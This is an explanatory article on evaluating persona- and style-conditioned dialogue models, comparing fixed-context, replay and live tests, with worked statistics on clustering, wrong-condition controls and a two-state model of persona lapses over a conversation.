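# Testing conditioned dialogue models on fixed conversations and in live interaction

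## Two separate choices: where the history comes from and what is scored

A dialogue model is a program, now almost always a large language model, that takes the conversation so far and produces the next message. Developers often want that message to express a particular persona, emotion or style, such as a pirate's speech, a consoling tone or short sentences. The *condition* is the trait or instruction the model should express, and *conditioned generation* is producing replies under that condition.

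The conditions vary widely. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50, including writing in capital letters, using double spacing, and acting as a vegan advocate, an extravert or Marie Curie. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models on 11 personas, including a "nonchalant" assistant that gives simple advice and reminds people that most things aren't a big deal.

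Before testing whether a model stays nonchalant, an evaluator has to decide whose messages make up the conversation preceding the reply and whether to score a single reply or a whole conversation. The term "turn-level evaluation" can refer to either choice, and published results with that label come from quite different tests.

### Ways to apply a condition

The simplest way to condition a dialogue model is a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, a 2026 paper on making models follow such instructions more or less strongly, describes prompting as still the dominant approach. One sentence may be enough. Bas and Novak wrote "You are" and a description of the persona in front of each question.

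Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the persona needs no instruction. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona and gave them to a teacher model, which answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements. They then used direct preference optimisation to train it towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Finally, they trained it on 12,000 transcripts it had generated by reflecting on its character or talking with a copy of itself.

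Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside it, while the model runs, and leaves its weights unchanged. *BILLY* (2025), a paper on merging steering vectors, explains that a steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the wanted behaviour. To find one, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that evoke a behaviour and five that evoke its opposite or something neutral, and paired each with 20 questions. They recorded the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and subtracted the average for the second group from the average for the first. During generation they multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it back at the same layer. As they raised the coefficient, the behaviour grew stronger and then faded, while the replies became steadily less coherent.

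Which conditioning method works better depends on the condition. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 for prompting the same model. On public figures, steering scored 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. A test result therefore applies to the combination of a condition and the method used to apply it.

Those scores measure *adherence*, how strongly a reply expresses the condition on a stated measure. Here the *judge*, the person or language model that does the scoring, was GPT-4.1 with a separate rubric for each trait. Adherence means little without an *unconditioned baseline*, the same model run without the condition, because some assistants are fairly relaxed to begin with.

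### One notation for three tests

Suppose a user tells the nonchalant assistant that they paid the rent three days late and asks whether they will be evicted. A human writer, playing the assistant, answers, "Almost certainly not. Drop the landlord a line and enjoy your evening." The user replies, "I did, an hour ago. Nothing yet." This conversation has three *turns*, where a turn is one message by one speaker. Published counts can differ because some papers treat a message and its reply as a single turn. The model under test must now write the assistant's next reply.

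The model draws its second reply, r₂, from a distribution that depends on the condition c, the history h₂ and the user's latest message u₂, written r₂ ~ f(c, h₂, u₂). Strictly, the *history* is everything before the reply, including the latest message. The notation lists that message separately because a tester can take it from a recording and still keep the model's own replies in the earlier turns. Below, capital letters mark recorded turns, and small letters mark turns produced during the test.

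| Test | How the second reply comes about | What happens to it after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context test | r₂ ~ f(c, (U₁, R₁), U₂) | The tester discards it; the next history contains the recorded R₂ |
| Replay test | r₂ ~ f(c, (U₁, r₁), U₂) | It stays in the history; the next recorded user message follows regardless |
| Live test | r₂ ~ f(c, (u₁, r₁), u₂), with u₂ a reaction to r₁ | It stays in the history, and the user reacts to it |

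In the fixed-context test, the model continues from a *gold context*, a history taken from a recorded reference conversation, usually one written by people. *Borrowed history* is the broader term for any history whose model-side turns came from a source other than the model under test, such as another chatbot's transcript.

The replay test begins with the model's own answer to the question about the rent. Suppose it was "A late payment can breach the lease, so read yours tonight." That is a *lapse*, a turn in which the model fails to express the condition, and it stays in the history from then on. The recorded user was responding to advice to write to the landlord, so the next line, "I did, an hour ago. Nothing yet," makes less sense after advice to read a lease.

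A live user would have reacted to the lapse. The next message might have been "I've read it. It says they can start proceedings. What do I do?", and the model would have had to stay nonchalant with a person it had just frightened. The user in a live test may be a person or a *simulated user*, a language model or program that plays the part. The whole conversation between the user and the model is the *trajectory*. *Drift* is a systematic change in adherence as the conversation goes on, so one alarming remark about a lease doesn't count as drift.

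All three formulas are identical at the first reply if the opening message is the same, because there is no history yet. The tests can differ only from the second reply onwards, so a test made up of isolated questions cannot measure the difference.

Other papers make similar distinctions. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) lists three approaches: a user simulator, user messages fixed in advance, and evaluation on the true history up to the current turn. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey since extended to papers from April 2026, formally defines two kinds of benchmark. A static benchmark is a fixed collection of histories and target replies, while in an interactive one the next input depends on the model's last reply. A replay test fits neither definition well, because its histories vary with the model but its user messages don't.

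### One reply or a whole conversation

The source of the history leaves open what the judge scores, and all four combinations occur.

*CONFETTI* scores single replies to conversation histories that the model did not produce. It measures how well models call software functions in the middle of a conversation. Amazon researchers cut 109 human-written conversations at the points where the agent should call a function, which produced 506 examples. Each model gets the conversation up to the cut and supplies the next step. The same design for the rent conversation would show the model three recorded turns and have the judge rate the fourth for nonchalance.

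A tester can also combine borrowed histories with a score for the whole conversation, by generating each assistant reply in a recorded conversation separately from the gold context at that point and then computing one figure for all the replies. *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes both systems that receive the gold history at every turn and success rates that measure whether a system supplied everything the user requested. *CONFETTI* does something similar on a small scale when it multiplies the scores for successive function calls, each predicted with the correct earlier calls already in place. The replies scored this way never belonged to one conversation, so the combined figure describes an exchange that no user had. For example, the model might make the alarming remark about the lease in its first reply, then give a relaxed second reply after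 seeing the human writer's calm answer in place of its own.

A judge can also score single replies from a conversation the model itself held. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues did this for Meena, a Google chatbot, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). Crowd workers chatted with it about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the context. A hundred chats per model gave at least 700 labelled replies. Other people can also rate the replies after the chat. For *What is wrong with you?* (2022), a paper on automatic dialogue evaluation, three outside raters scored each chatbot reply in 119 existing live conversations. Their agreement was modest (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

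The remaining combination is a live conversation with one score at the end. In the Alexa Prize competition, members of the public talked to chatbots through Amazon's voice assistant and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how much they would like to speak with the bot again. This rating gives no information about individual turns, as *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) acknowledges, so the organisers also had annotators review conversations turn by turn.

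Some designs fall between these categories. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with two models at once. After each message, the worker saw a reply from each model and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The user is live and workers judge one reply at a time, but the history soon contains turns from both models, so each model responds to a history partly borrowed from the other.

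Scoring single turns and scoring whole dialogues can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbots. *DynaEval* (2021), which proposed an automatic score for whole dialogues, cites an earlier finding that leading chatbots beat humans on several turn-level criteria, including interestingness, but were rated far below humans for coherence and likability over a whole dialogue. It makes sense to collect both kinds of score if the budget allows. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), simulated users with assigned personas hold emotionally difficult conversations with chatbots, and a language model scores both each reply and the complete dialogue.

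The term "turn-level" is ambiguous. Alkhouli and colleagues use it for a test on histories taken from existing conversations, while the Alexa Prize organisers used it for scores on single replies in live conversations. Smith and colleagues use more careful terms, with "single-turn" for replies to gold contexts and "per-turn" for ratings within a full conversation.

### Why fixed contexts became standard

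Fixed contexts are easy to reuse. The Meena team collected 1,477 of them, each one to three turns long, as a "common benchmark to easily compare models". A new model produces one reply to each context and five crowd workers label each reply, so nobody has to hold a conversation. Because every model answers the same contexts, one can't score higher than another just by meeting friendlier users. Similarly, Smith and colleagues point out that when raters judge existing conversations, later papers can compare a new system with old ones without collecting the old data again.

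Alkhouli and colleagues also argue that using the true history makes it easier to attribute results to the model. A simulated user makes its own mistakes, which can obscure how well the model performed. Scripted user messages are written for one path through the conversation and penalise a model that takes another, perhaps equally good, one. With the true history, the tester can compare the model's behaviour at one turn directly with a labelled answer. The researchers concede that good earlier replies can serve the model as worked examples and raise its later scores.

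These are good reasons for comparing models on single replies, but they don't bear on whether a model can hold a conversation, and researchers objected early on that ground. In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) reviewed the usual ways of checking a model against reference replies: the probability it assigns to them, the overlap in wording, and comparison by human annotators. Under each, they wrote, the model "does not see its own responses in the dialogue history". Better annotators or a better metric would not have answered this objection, because it concerns what the model is given as input, not how its replies are judged.

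Their alternative was a live chat of at least five turns with a randomly chosen version of the model. Afterwards the annotator scored the conversation from 1 to 4 and marked its good and bad exchanges, so the judgments of the whole conversation and of individual exchanges came from the same chat. But some annotators were so much more generous than others that Kulikov and Miller had to estimate each person's bias statistically before comparing versions.

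Two years later, practice had hardly changed. Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, examined 20 papers on open-domain dialogue published since 2018. Sixteen used what they called static evaluation, in which people judge a system's reply to an excerpt from a human conversation. Two used interactive evaluation, and one of those, the Meena paper, used both. The sample was small and hand-picked, but these counts leave little doubt that static evaluation was the norm. Finch and Choi also noted that because the system writes only the last utterance of a static excerpt, it is hard to judge whether its replies cohere with one another.

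Their static and interactive categories differ in both the source of the history and the unit scored, because they define interactive evaluation as one where the person who chats also judges, at the end of the chat. Meena's evaluation already fit neither category, since it collected a label for each reply during live chats.

### Present practice

Live tests are much more common today, but fixed material is still a large part of the field. The survey by Li and colleagues classes most benchmarks modelled on MT-Bench, a widely used set of 80 two-turn dialogues, as static. Many of the multi-turn benchmarks it lists are also short. The 1,388 dialogues in MT-Bench-101 average about three turns. There are exceptions, such as EvolIF, which continues until the user's patience runs out, but the survey still finds measures of sustained performance beyond ten turns underdeveloped. Guan, Wang and colleagues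 (2025) reviewed nearly 250 sources in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* and likewise argue for judging agents on whole dialogues as well as single exchanges.

Papers on conditioned models now often combine two designs. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) chose its steering strengths on single-turn results and then checked them in conversation. A steered copy of a model played the assistant and an unsteered copy played the user, for 5 turns in the honesty scenarios and 10 in the compassion scenarios.

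The two designs can give different results. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) reports on steering a model towards empathy, with three annotators rating each sampled item. The steered model did significantly better than a prompted one on several dimensions in the single-turn setting, but no comparison reached significance in the multi-turn setting. These ratings therefore establish a gain in empathy only for single replies, although a real multi-turn advantage may have gone undetected because the annotators saw only 200 items per domain, divided among the variants.

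## Running a turn-level test on fixed conversations

To measure a condition's effect with a fixed-context test, an evaluator has the model write each reply twice from the same history, taken from an existing conversation, once with the condition and once without it. If a judge finds the conditioned replies more nonchalant, the difference can't be due to easier users or a more relaxing topic.

A hypothetical test of the nonchalant assistant has 200 contexts, five from each of 40 conversations, and a judge rates every reply for nonchalance from 1 to 5.

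### Sampling contexts and generating replies

Contexts are easy to obtain because one conversation yields many of them. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) worked with EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection of conversations about emotional situations. They paired each message with the next one and supplied the earlier conversation as context. This gave them 76,489 items, of which they kept 8,397 for testing.

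The sample should include contexts where the condition shouldn't show in the reply. *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) sorts contexts by whether the topic of the user's last message matches any of the persona's attributes. If none match, the better reply leaves the persona out, and the paper counts irrelevant or excessive persona detail as "overuse". For example, a character who keeps bees can mention them when the user asks about weekends, but not when the user wants a train time. The nonchalance test should likewise include a few users with real emergencies. Otherwise, a model that responds nonchalantly to someone with chest pains could get full marks.

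Everything except the condition should stay the same in both runs, including the model version, the rest of the system prompt and the length limit. An evaluator can also switch off random sampling, as Jisun (2026) did in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* when steering three small open models towards empathy on 50 prompts. Each prompt then produced exactly one reply at each steering strength. This removes random variation from the comparison but hides how much replies vary when sampling is on. An evaluator who cares about that variation can instead draw several replies per context and average their scores. The extra replies give a better estimate for each context, but they don't count as extra contexts.

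### Wrong-condition controls

Comparing replies with and without the condition is not enough to isolate the effect of nonchalance. A persona instruction also makes the prompt longer, and steering disturbs a model's activations whichever way it pushes them. Either change could alter the replies by itself.

A wrong-condition control applies a different condition by the same method and scores the replies for the original trait. In the invented test, the model would answer the 200 contexts a third time under an equally long instruction to be formal, and the judge would rate those replies for nonchalance too. If their scores rise as much as they did under the instruction to be nonchalant, the content of that instruction isn't responsible for the gain.

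Jisun's results show why a comparison with the unsteered model is not enough. One steering direction, Resonance, stood for sharing a person's feelings, and another, Recognition, for conveying an understanding of them. A classifier scored the emotional warmth of each reply from 0 to 2. Steering towards Resonance produced statistically significant gains over the unsteered model of 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Compared with steering towards Recognition, it scored 0.31 higher in Qwen and 0.14 higher in Llama, but 0.01 lower in Gemma, where the unsteered baseline alone would have suggested a small success.

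For steering, a random direction is another useful control, provided it has the same magnitude as the real direction and is applied at the same layer. The number of random directions limits how small the p-value can be. Jisun used 12, so even a real direction that beat them all could reach a p-value of only 1 in 13. Reaching 1 in 20 takes 19 random directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds a control that keeps the original data but shuffles the labels marking which examples show the trait. These controls mostly had no effect, but for sycophancy they lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, while the real direction raised it by 42.5 points. Because a control can itself change the score, it makes sense to report the difference from both the unconditioned baseline and the control.

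If a condition has many possible values, the evaluator can try them all on one context. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotional state. Dindar and colleagues gave it and six other systems the same neutral queries with 12 different stated emotions, then measured how much the replies to each query overlapped. The average word overlap was 0.22 for their assistant and 0.65 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which evidently wrote much the same reply whatever the user's emotion. A model that replied at random would also have low overlap, so they considered overlap together with ratings of how well the replies suited the emotion. As they added more noise to the emotion signal, the judge's score fell steadily from 4.32 to 3.30 out of 5, which is good evidence that the model uses the signal.

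### Blind scoring

The judge should see the replies in random order, without knowing which run produced them. Jin and colleagues had 20 annotators make 800 blind choices between pairs of replies, including a comparison with their control signal set to zero. Their system won 62.2% of the judgments that weren't ties. A win rate like this should be reported with the number of ties, because it can be high even when annotators usually see no difference.

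Blinding is imperfect when the condition is easy to recognise, as pirate speech is. Mixing in the wrong-condition replies helps, because the judge then can't simply sort everything into treated and untreated.

Before interpreting a result of "no effect", the evaluator also has to show that the judge can detect one. Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier couldn't reliably tell the replies in a pair apart, so Jisun reported the effect of steering on understanding as unmeasurable instead of absent. Human judges need the same check. Six volunteers compared replies written to differ in warmth and picked the intended one in only 23 of 42 judgments.

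### Analysing paired differences

For each of the n contexts, the evaluator subtracts the score without the condition from the score with it to get a difference, D. The mean of these differences is the estimated effect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives its standard error as √(Var(D)/n).

Pairing helps because some contexts draw calm replies under either condition. Suppose both sets of scores in the invented test have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6. The variance of the differences is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the standard error is √(0.8/200), or 0.063. It would be 0.100 if each condition used separate contexts. If the mean difference is 0.15 points, the paired 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27, which excludes zero.

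That interval is too narrow, though, because it treats 200 differences from 40 conversations as independent. If the nonchalance instruction works well at one point in a conversation about rent, it will probably work well two turns later. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which comes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

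design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of contexts per conversation, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. With five contexts per conversation and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 200 replies under each condition give as much information as about 111 independent replies. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.8, to 0.085. The interval now runs from −0.02 to 0.32, which includes zero, so the apparent effect may be due to chance.

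Scoring more turns from the same conversations helps less than one might expect:

| Contexts sampled | Replies per condition | Design effect at ρ = 0.2 | Equivalent independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from each of 40 conversations | 200 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 20 from each of 40 conversations | 800 | 4.8 | 167 |
| 2 from each of 100 conversations | 200 | 1.2 | 167 |
| 1 from each of 200 conversations | 200 | 1.0 | 200 |

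If scores from the same conversation have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, testing two contexts from each of 100 conversations estimates the mean score as precisely as testing 20 from each of 40, and requires a quarter as many replies to be generated and scored. Adding more turns from the same 40 conversations can never give more precision than 40/0.2 = 200 independent replies would.

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and measured values differ widely. *GEMCo* (2026), which analyses counselling conversations, reports values between 0.031 and 0.040 for labelled passages from the same conversation. *Who Gets Named* (2026), on when language models name individuals, reports 0.258 for answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt, carried as much information as 407 independent answers. In the invented test, these values would make the 200 replies equivalent to about 98 to 178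 independent replies.

For a paired comparison, the evaluator needs the ρ of the differences, which can be very different from the ρ of the raw scores. If one conversation is calmer than another, both models' replies score high there, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. *Who Gets Named* notes that the ordinary design effect would correct in the wrong direction when comparing models on the same prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates ρ from the differences between pairs of models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subject categories, the median ρ was 0.001. But each category had about 859 questions, so the median design effect was still 1.88, and for one pair of models it was 31.5.

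Instead of using the formula, the evaluator can resample whole conversations. For the invented test, a computer draws 40 conversations at random with replacement, keeps all five differences from each, and calculates the mean. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the means gives the interval. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) applied this method to counselling dialogues and found that intervals for 24 correlations were wider by a median factor of 1.725 than when single utterances were resampled. In Schessl's own corpus, 46.2% of the associations that had passed an ordinary test were no longer significant under a stricter procedure. However, one user had supplied 79.1% of that data, and almost every finding remained significant on three public corpora. The size of the problem depends on the data, but checking takes little effort. With only a few conversations, resampling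 can produce false positives.

### What the test can show

A well-run test of this kind estimates the condition's immediate effect, averaged over the sampled histories. The invented test could support the claim that "the instruction raises nonchalance in the next reply by 0.4 points, given these human-written histories". An effect size is easier to interpret beside a difference that people already recognise. Jisun compared the 0.29-point gain from steering Qwen with the 1.10-point gap between the same model's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, and the gain was about a quarter of the gap.

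The test can also compare models. If two models answer the same 200 contexts under the same instruction, the difference in their mean scores shows which one follows the instruction better on those contexts. This is not a general ranking, because different conversation histories could change the result.

A turn-level test is perhaps most useful for catching regressions, where a new model version does worse than the old one. The evaluator stores the contexts and the old replies, generates new replies after each update, and looks for contexts where a nonchalant reply has become a lapse. The judge must also stay the same. If the judge is a language model and its provider updates it, the evaluator should have it score the old replies again. It's also wise to withhold some contexts from the developers, who may otherwise tune the model to the stored set.

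None of these results includes the effect of the model's own earlier lapses, because the next context always restores the borrowed history.

### How the history moves the score

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, measured how much the borrowed turns matter. They took five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 rounds, kept every user message and plot event, and had the character's turns rewritten in two ways. The better version was specific, natural and true to the character. The worse version conveyed the same facts in generic, repetitive language with less detail. Neither version could add facts, contradict the story or step out of the role.

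Four models each replied at 20 points in both versions of each conversation, which gave 100 replies per model and version. At each point the model saw the rewritten history and the real user's latest message, but not its own earlier replies. A judge rated the overall role-playing quality of each reply from 1 to 5.

| Model | After the better history | After the worse history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
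| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 4.64 | 4.30 | 0.33 |

The users and the plot were identical, so the average difference of a third of a point came from the quality of the character's earlier lines, which the tested models had not written. The gaps between models also changed. GPT-5.1 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.37 after the better history and by 0.84 after the worse one. A benchmark built from polished conversations would therefore make these two models look much closer than a benchmark built from dull ones would.

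Zhu and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history but below it after the worse one. That reversal depends on a difference of 0.01, 4.33 against 4.34. The ratings are whole numbers and each mean covers 100 replies, so one extra point on a single reply would have produced a tie. The replies also come from only five conversations. If ρ were 0.2, 100 such replies would be equivalent to only about 21 independent ones. The experiment gives good reason to think that history changes scores, but no real evidence that it changes this ranking.

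The third arm of the experiment, which used the original histories, is harder to interpret because the four models didn't each continue them. It had a single set of 100 reference replies, with a mean score of 4.43. Zhu and colleagues report that better histories raised scores by 0.21 relative to this reference and worse ones lowered them by 0.13. These figures mix the effect of the history with differences between the reference replies and the models' own writing. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 above the reference even after the worse history, and the dull writing is very unlikely to have helped it. The gap between the two rewritten versions is easier to interpret because each model continued both.

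A better history could raise scores by improving what the model writes or by changing how the judge rates the same reply. To separate these explanations, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies fixed and swapped the histories shown to the judge, for all 400 combinations of model, conversation and position.

| History shown to the judge | Replies written after the worse history | Replies written after the better history |
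|---|---|---|
| Better | 3.85 | 4.64 |
| Worse | 4.30 | 4.50 |

Replies written after the better history scored 0.79 higher when the judge saw the better history, and 0.20 higher when it saw the worse one. The average, reported as +0.49, is the effect of the history on the replies themselves. Showing the judge the better history lowered the score of the weaker replies by 0.45 and raised that of the stronger replies by 0.14, for an average effect of −0.16. The two effects add up to the original gap of 0.33. The gap therefore exists because the models wrote better replies after better histories, and it would have been larger if the visible history had not affected the judge's scores.

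Zhu and colleagues attribute the judge's reaction to contrast, arguing that a weak reply looks worse after strong writing. But the stronger replies also scored lower when the judge saw them after the worse history. Both sets of replies scored highest after the history that had produced them, so the judge may have disliked a break in style, though the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

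It also measured overall quality, not adherence to one trait. The effect on a trait could be larger, because a history that already shows the condition gives the model something to copy. Alkhouli and colleagues warn that such copying can artificially inflate later scores, and they suggest it as a possible reason why Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in the longer conversations of their benchmark. Only 25 of the examples in that comparison had more than ten user turns, so the improvement itself is uncertain. Still, ten calm replies by a human writer give the model ten examples of nonchalance to copy, so a rise in adherence with the length of a gold context doesn't show that the model would become more nonchalant in its own conversations.

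However, a correct history doesn't always help much. In *OmniAssistBench*, Sun, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about a video over several turns. They ran open-source models once with the models' own earlier answers in the history and once with correct answers instead. The correct answers could improve scores, but the gain was "not always obvious". The models quickly copied the brief format of the correct answers but failed to connect the content of those answers with the video. Copying the format did little for accuracy, but in a test of the condition "write short replies", it would have looked like excellent adherence.

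Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that some models can also distinguish inserted replies from their own and may return to their default behaviour.

### Checks on the influence of the history

The most direct check is to vary the quality of the borrowed turns, as Zhu and colleagues did. The evaluator rewrites the model-side turns in a better and a worse style, keeps the facts and user messages the same, and runs every condition on both versions. The evaluator should then report each condition's effect separately for each version, since an average could hide the fact that a condition works only after well-written turns.

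A similar check varies whether the history already shows the condition. For the invented test, the evaluator would write a plain and a nonchalant version of the assistant's earlier turns. The scores might come out like this:

| | Plain history | Nonchalant history |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| With the instruction | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Effect of the instruction | 1.4 | 0.6 |

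An evaluator who tested only nonchalant histories and reported the score of 4.1 would credit the instruction with calmness that mostly came from the history. Reporting only the difference of 0.6 would underestimate what the instruction can do after plain turns. An alarmed version is also useful, because a model in use will sometimes have to continue after a reply that didn't fit the persona.

The length and subject of the history can also affect the results. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) placed parts of long, previously generated dialogues before their test questions, at ten lengths from zero to more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the persona and others were ordinary requests, such as planning a trip. With longer histories, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same models without a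 persona, particularly after the ordinary requests. Performance on questions about the persona's background or expertise also fell, but there the kind of dialogue made no significant difference. An evaluator can run a smaller version of this test by giving each context no history, the last few rounds or the full conversation. The run without history also shows how much of the result isolated questions would have given.

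To check the judge, the evaluator can have it score the same replies again with the earlier assistant turns hidden. Jisun similarly replaced the user's prompt with a constant placeholder, and the classifier still separated warm from neutral replies almost as well, so its score came from the replies themselves. A judge of nonchalance still needs to see the user's latest message, because a reply that is relaxed about a late rent payment may be dangerous if the user has chest pains. If hiding the earlier turns changes the size of the condition's effect, the evaluator should report both results and have people read the replies whose two scores differ most.

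## From single turns to a whole conversation: what can be inferred

Suppose the judge finds the persona in 97% of the nonchalant assistant's replies on a fixed-context test. To infer that the model sustains the persona through a conversation, a developer must also assume that it does as well after its own replies, and with users who have read those replies, as it did after the recorded ones.

"Sustains" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a late reply is as likely to be nonchalant as an early one, or that the conversation contains no lapse at all. Even if every reply independently had a 97% chance of being nonchalant, the chance of 20 nonchalant replies in a row would be 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so a developer who promised no lapses would be wrong nearly half the time. The weaker promise, that late replies are as likely to be nonchalant as early ones, depends on how earlier turns affect later ones.

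### Three paths to a late reply

By the twentieth reply, the condition can affect the model's output in three ways. On the *direct path*, the model reads the instruction, which is still in the prompt. On the *own-reply path*, it reads its first 19 replies, which the condition has shaped. On the *user path*, it reads the user's messages, which the condition has also shaped because the user was reacting to those replies.

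A user's reaction to one reply can make the persona easier or harder to maintain in the next. A user who gets a relaxed answer about late rent may calm down, which makes another relaxed answer easy to write. Another user may feel brushed off and ask the assistant to take the problem seriously, which is close to an instruction to drop the persona.

The three paths add up to the condition's total effect. Let S(c, r, u) be the average adherence of the late reply, where c is 1 if the condition is on for that reply and 0 if it is off, r is the assistant's earlier replies, and u is the user's messages. Live conversations without the condition produce r⁰ and u⁰, and live conversations with it produce r¹ and u¹. Finally, r′ is what the conditioned model writes when it gets the user messages u⁰. Then:

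total effect = S(1, r¹, u¹) − S(0, r⁰, u⁰)

direct path = S(1, r⁰, u⁰) − S(0, r⁰, u⁰)

own-reply path = S(1, r′, u⁰) − S(1, r⁰, u⁰)

user path = S(1, r¹, u¹) − S(1, r′, u⁰)

The middle terms cancel when the last three lines are added. With invented scores on the 1-to-5 scale, the sum might look like this:

| How the late reply came about | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Condition off throughout | 2.4 | |
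| Condition on for the late reply only | 3.6 | +1.2 (direct path) |
| Condition on throughout, user messages from the first row | 4.0 | +0.4 (own-reply path) |
| Condition on throughout, live user | 3.3 | −0.7 (user path) |

The total effect is 0.9, but an evaluator who measured only the direct path would report 1.2. The size of each path's effect also depends on the order in which the evaluator switches the paths on, because the instruction adds less when the conversation history is already relaxed.

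Each kind of test leaves different paths open:

| Test | Direct path | Own-reply path | User path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context test | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Replay test | Open | Open | Closed |
| Live test | Open | Open | Open |

A fixed-context test estimates the direct path, but it does so after a recorded writer's replies instead of r⁰. A replay test estimates the direct and own-reply paths together. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replay recorded user messages in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and say that their estimates exclude effects "mediated through later user adaptation". A live test estimates the total effect but can't, on its own, divide it among the paths.

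There is good evidence that the other speaker's messages can strongly affect a model's answers. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice maths questions and then sent the same follow-up nine times. "You are wrong" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, from 41.0% to 29.1% at its lowest point. When they simply repeated the question, accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. Most of the fall therefore came from what the user said rather than from the length of the conversation.

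Style can shift in the same way. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When the two models were different, they moved towards each other's style, but unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up habits such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. People won't influence a model in exactly the way another model does, but a test with recorded messages leaves out any such influence.

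### A two-state example

A simple model shows how much a 97% score can leave undetermined. Suppose each of the dialogue model's replies either adheres or lapses. Let *a* be the chance that a reply adheres if the previous one adhered, and *b* the chance that it adheres if the previous one lapsed.

If the gold contexts always show the persona, they contain no lapses, so the 97% measures a but not b.

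Let the conversation open with a scripted greeting in the persona, counted as reply 0, and let pₜ be the chance that reply t adheres. The model can reach an adherent reply from an adherent one or from a lapse, so:

pₜ = a·pₜ₋₁ + b·(1 − pₜ₋₁) = b + (a − b)·pₜ₋₁

In the long run pₜ stops changing. Setting pₜ and pₜ₋₁ to the same value π and solving gives:

π = b / (1 − a + b)

Subtracting π from both sides of the first equation gives pₜ − π = (a − b)(pₜ₋₁ − π). The distance from the long-run value therefore shrinks by the factor a − b at every reply. Since p₀ = 1:

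pₜ = π + (1 − π)(a − b)ᵗ

With a = 0.97, the results are:

| b | Average length of a lapse, in replies | Adherence at reply 20 | Long-run adherence | Expected lapsed replies in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.0 | 97% | 97% | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 93% | 93% | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 78% | 77% | 3.2 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 62% | 40% | 4.7 |

The long-run figures can be checked using average streak lengths. A streak of nonchalant replies lasts 1/(1 − a) replies on average, or about 33, and a streak of lapses lasts 1/b. With b = 0.10, the model alternates between averages of about 33 nonchalant replies and 10 lapses, so about 77% of its replies (33/43) are nonchalant.

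All four models would get the same score on the gold contexts. They would also have the same 54% chance of completing 20 replies without a lapse, because b matters only after the first lapse. They differ in whether a lapse is an isolated remark or leaves the model out of persona for most of the conversation.

Sampling error makes the prediction even less precise. If the 97% came from 194 of 200 independent replies, the 95% interval for a runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%. Even an evaluator who knew that b was exactly 0.10 could only narrow long-run adherence to between 61% and 88%.

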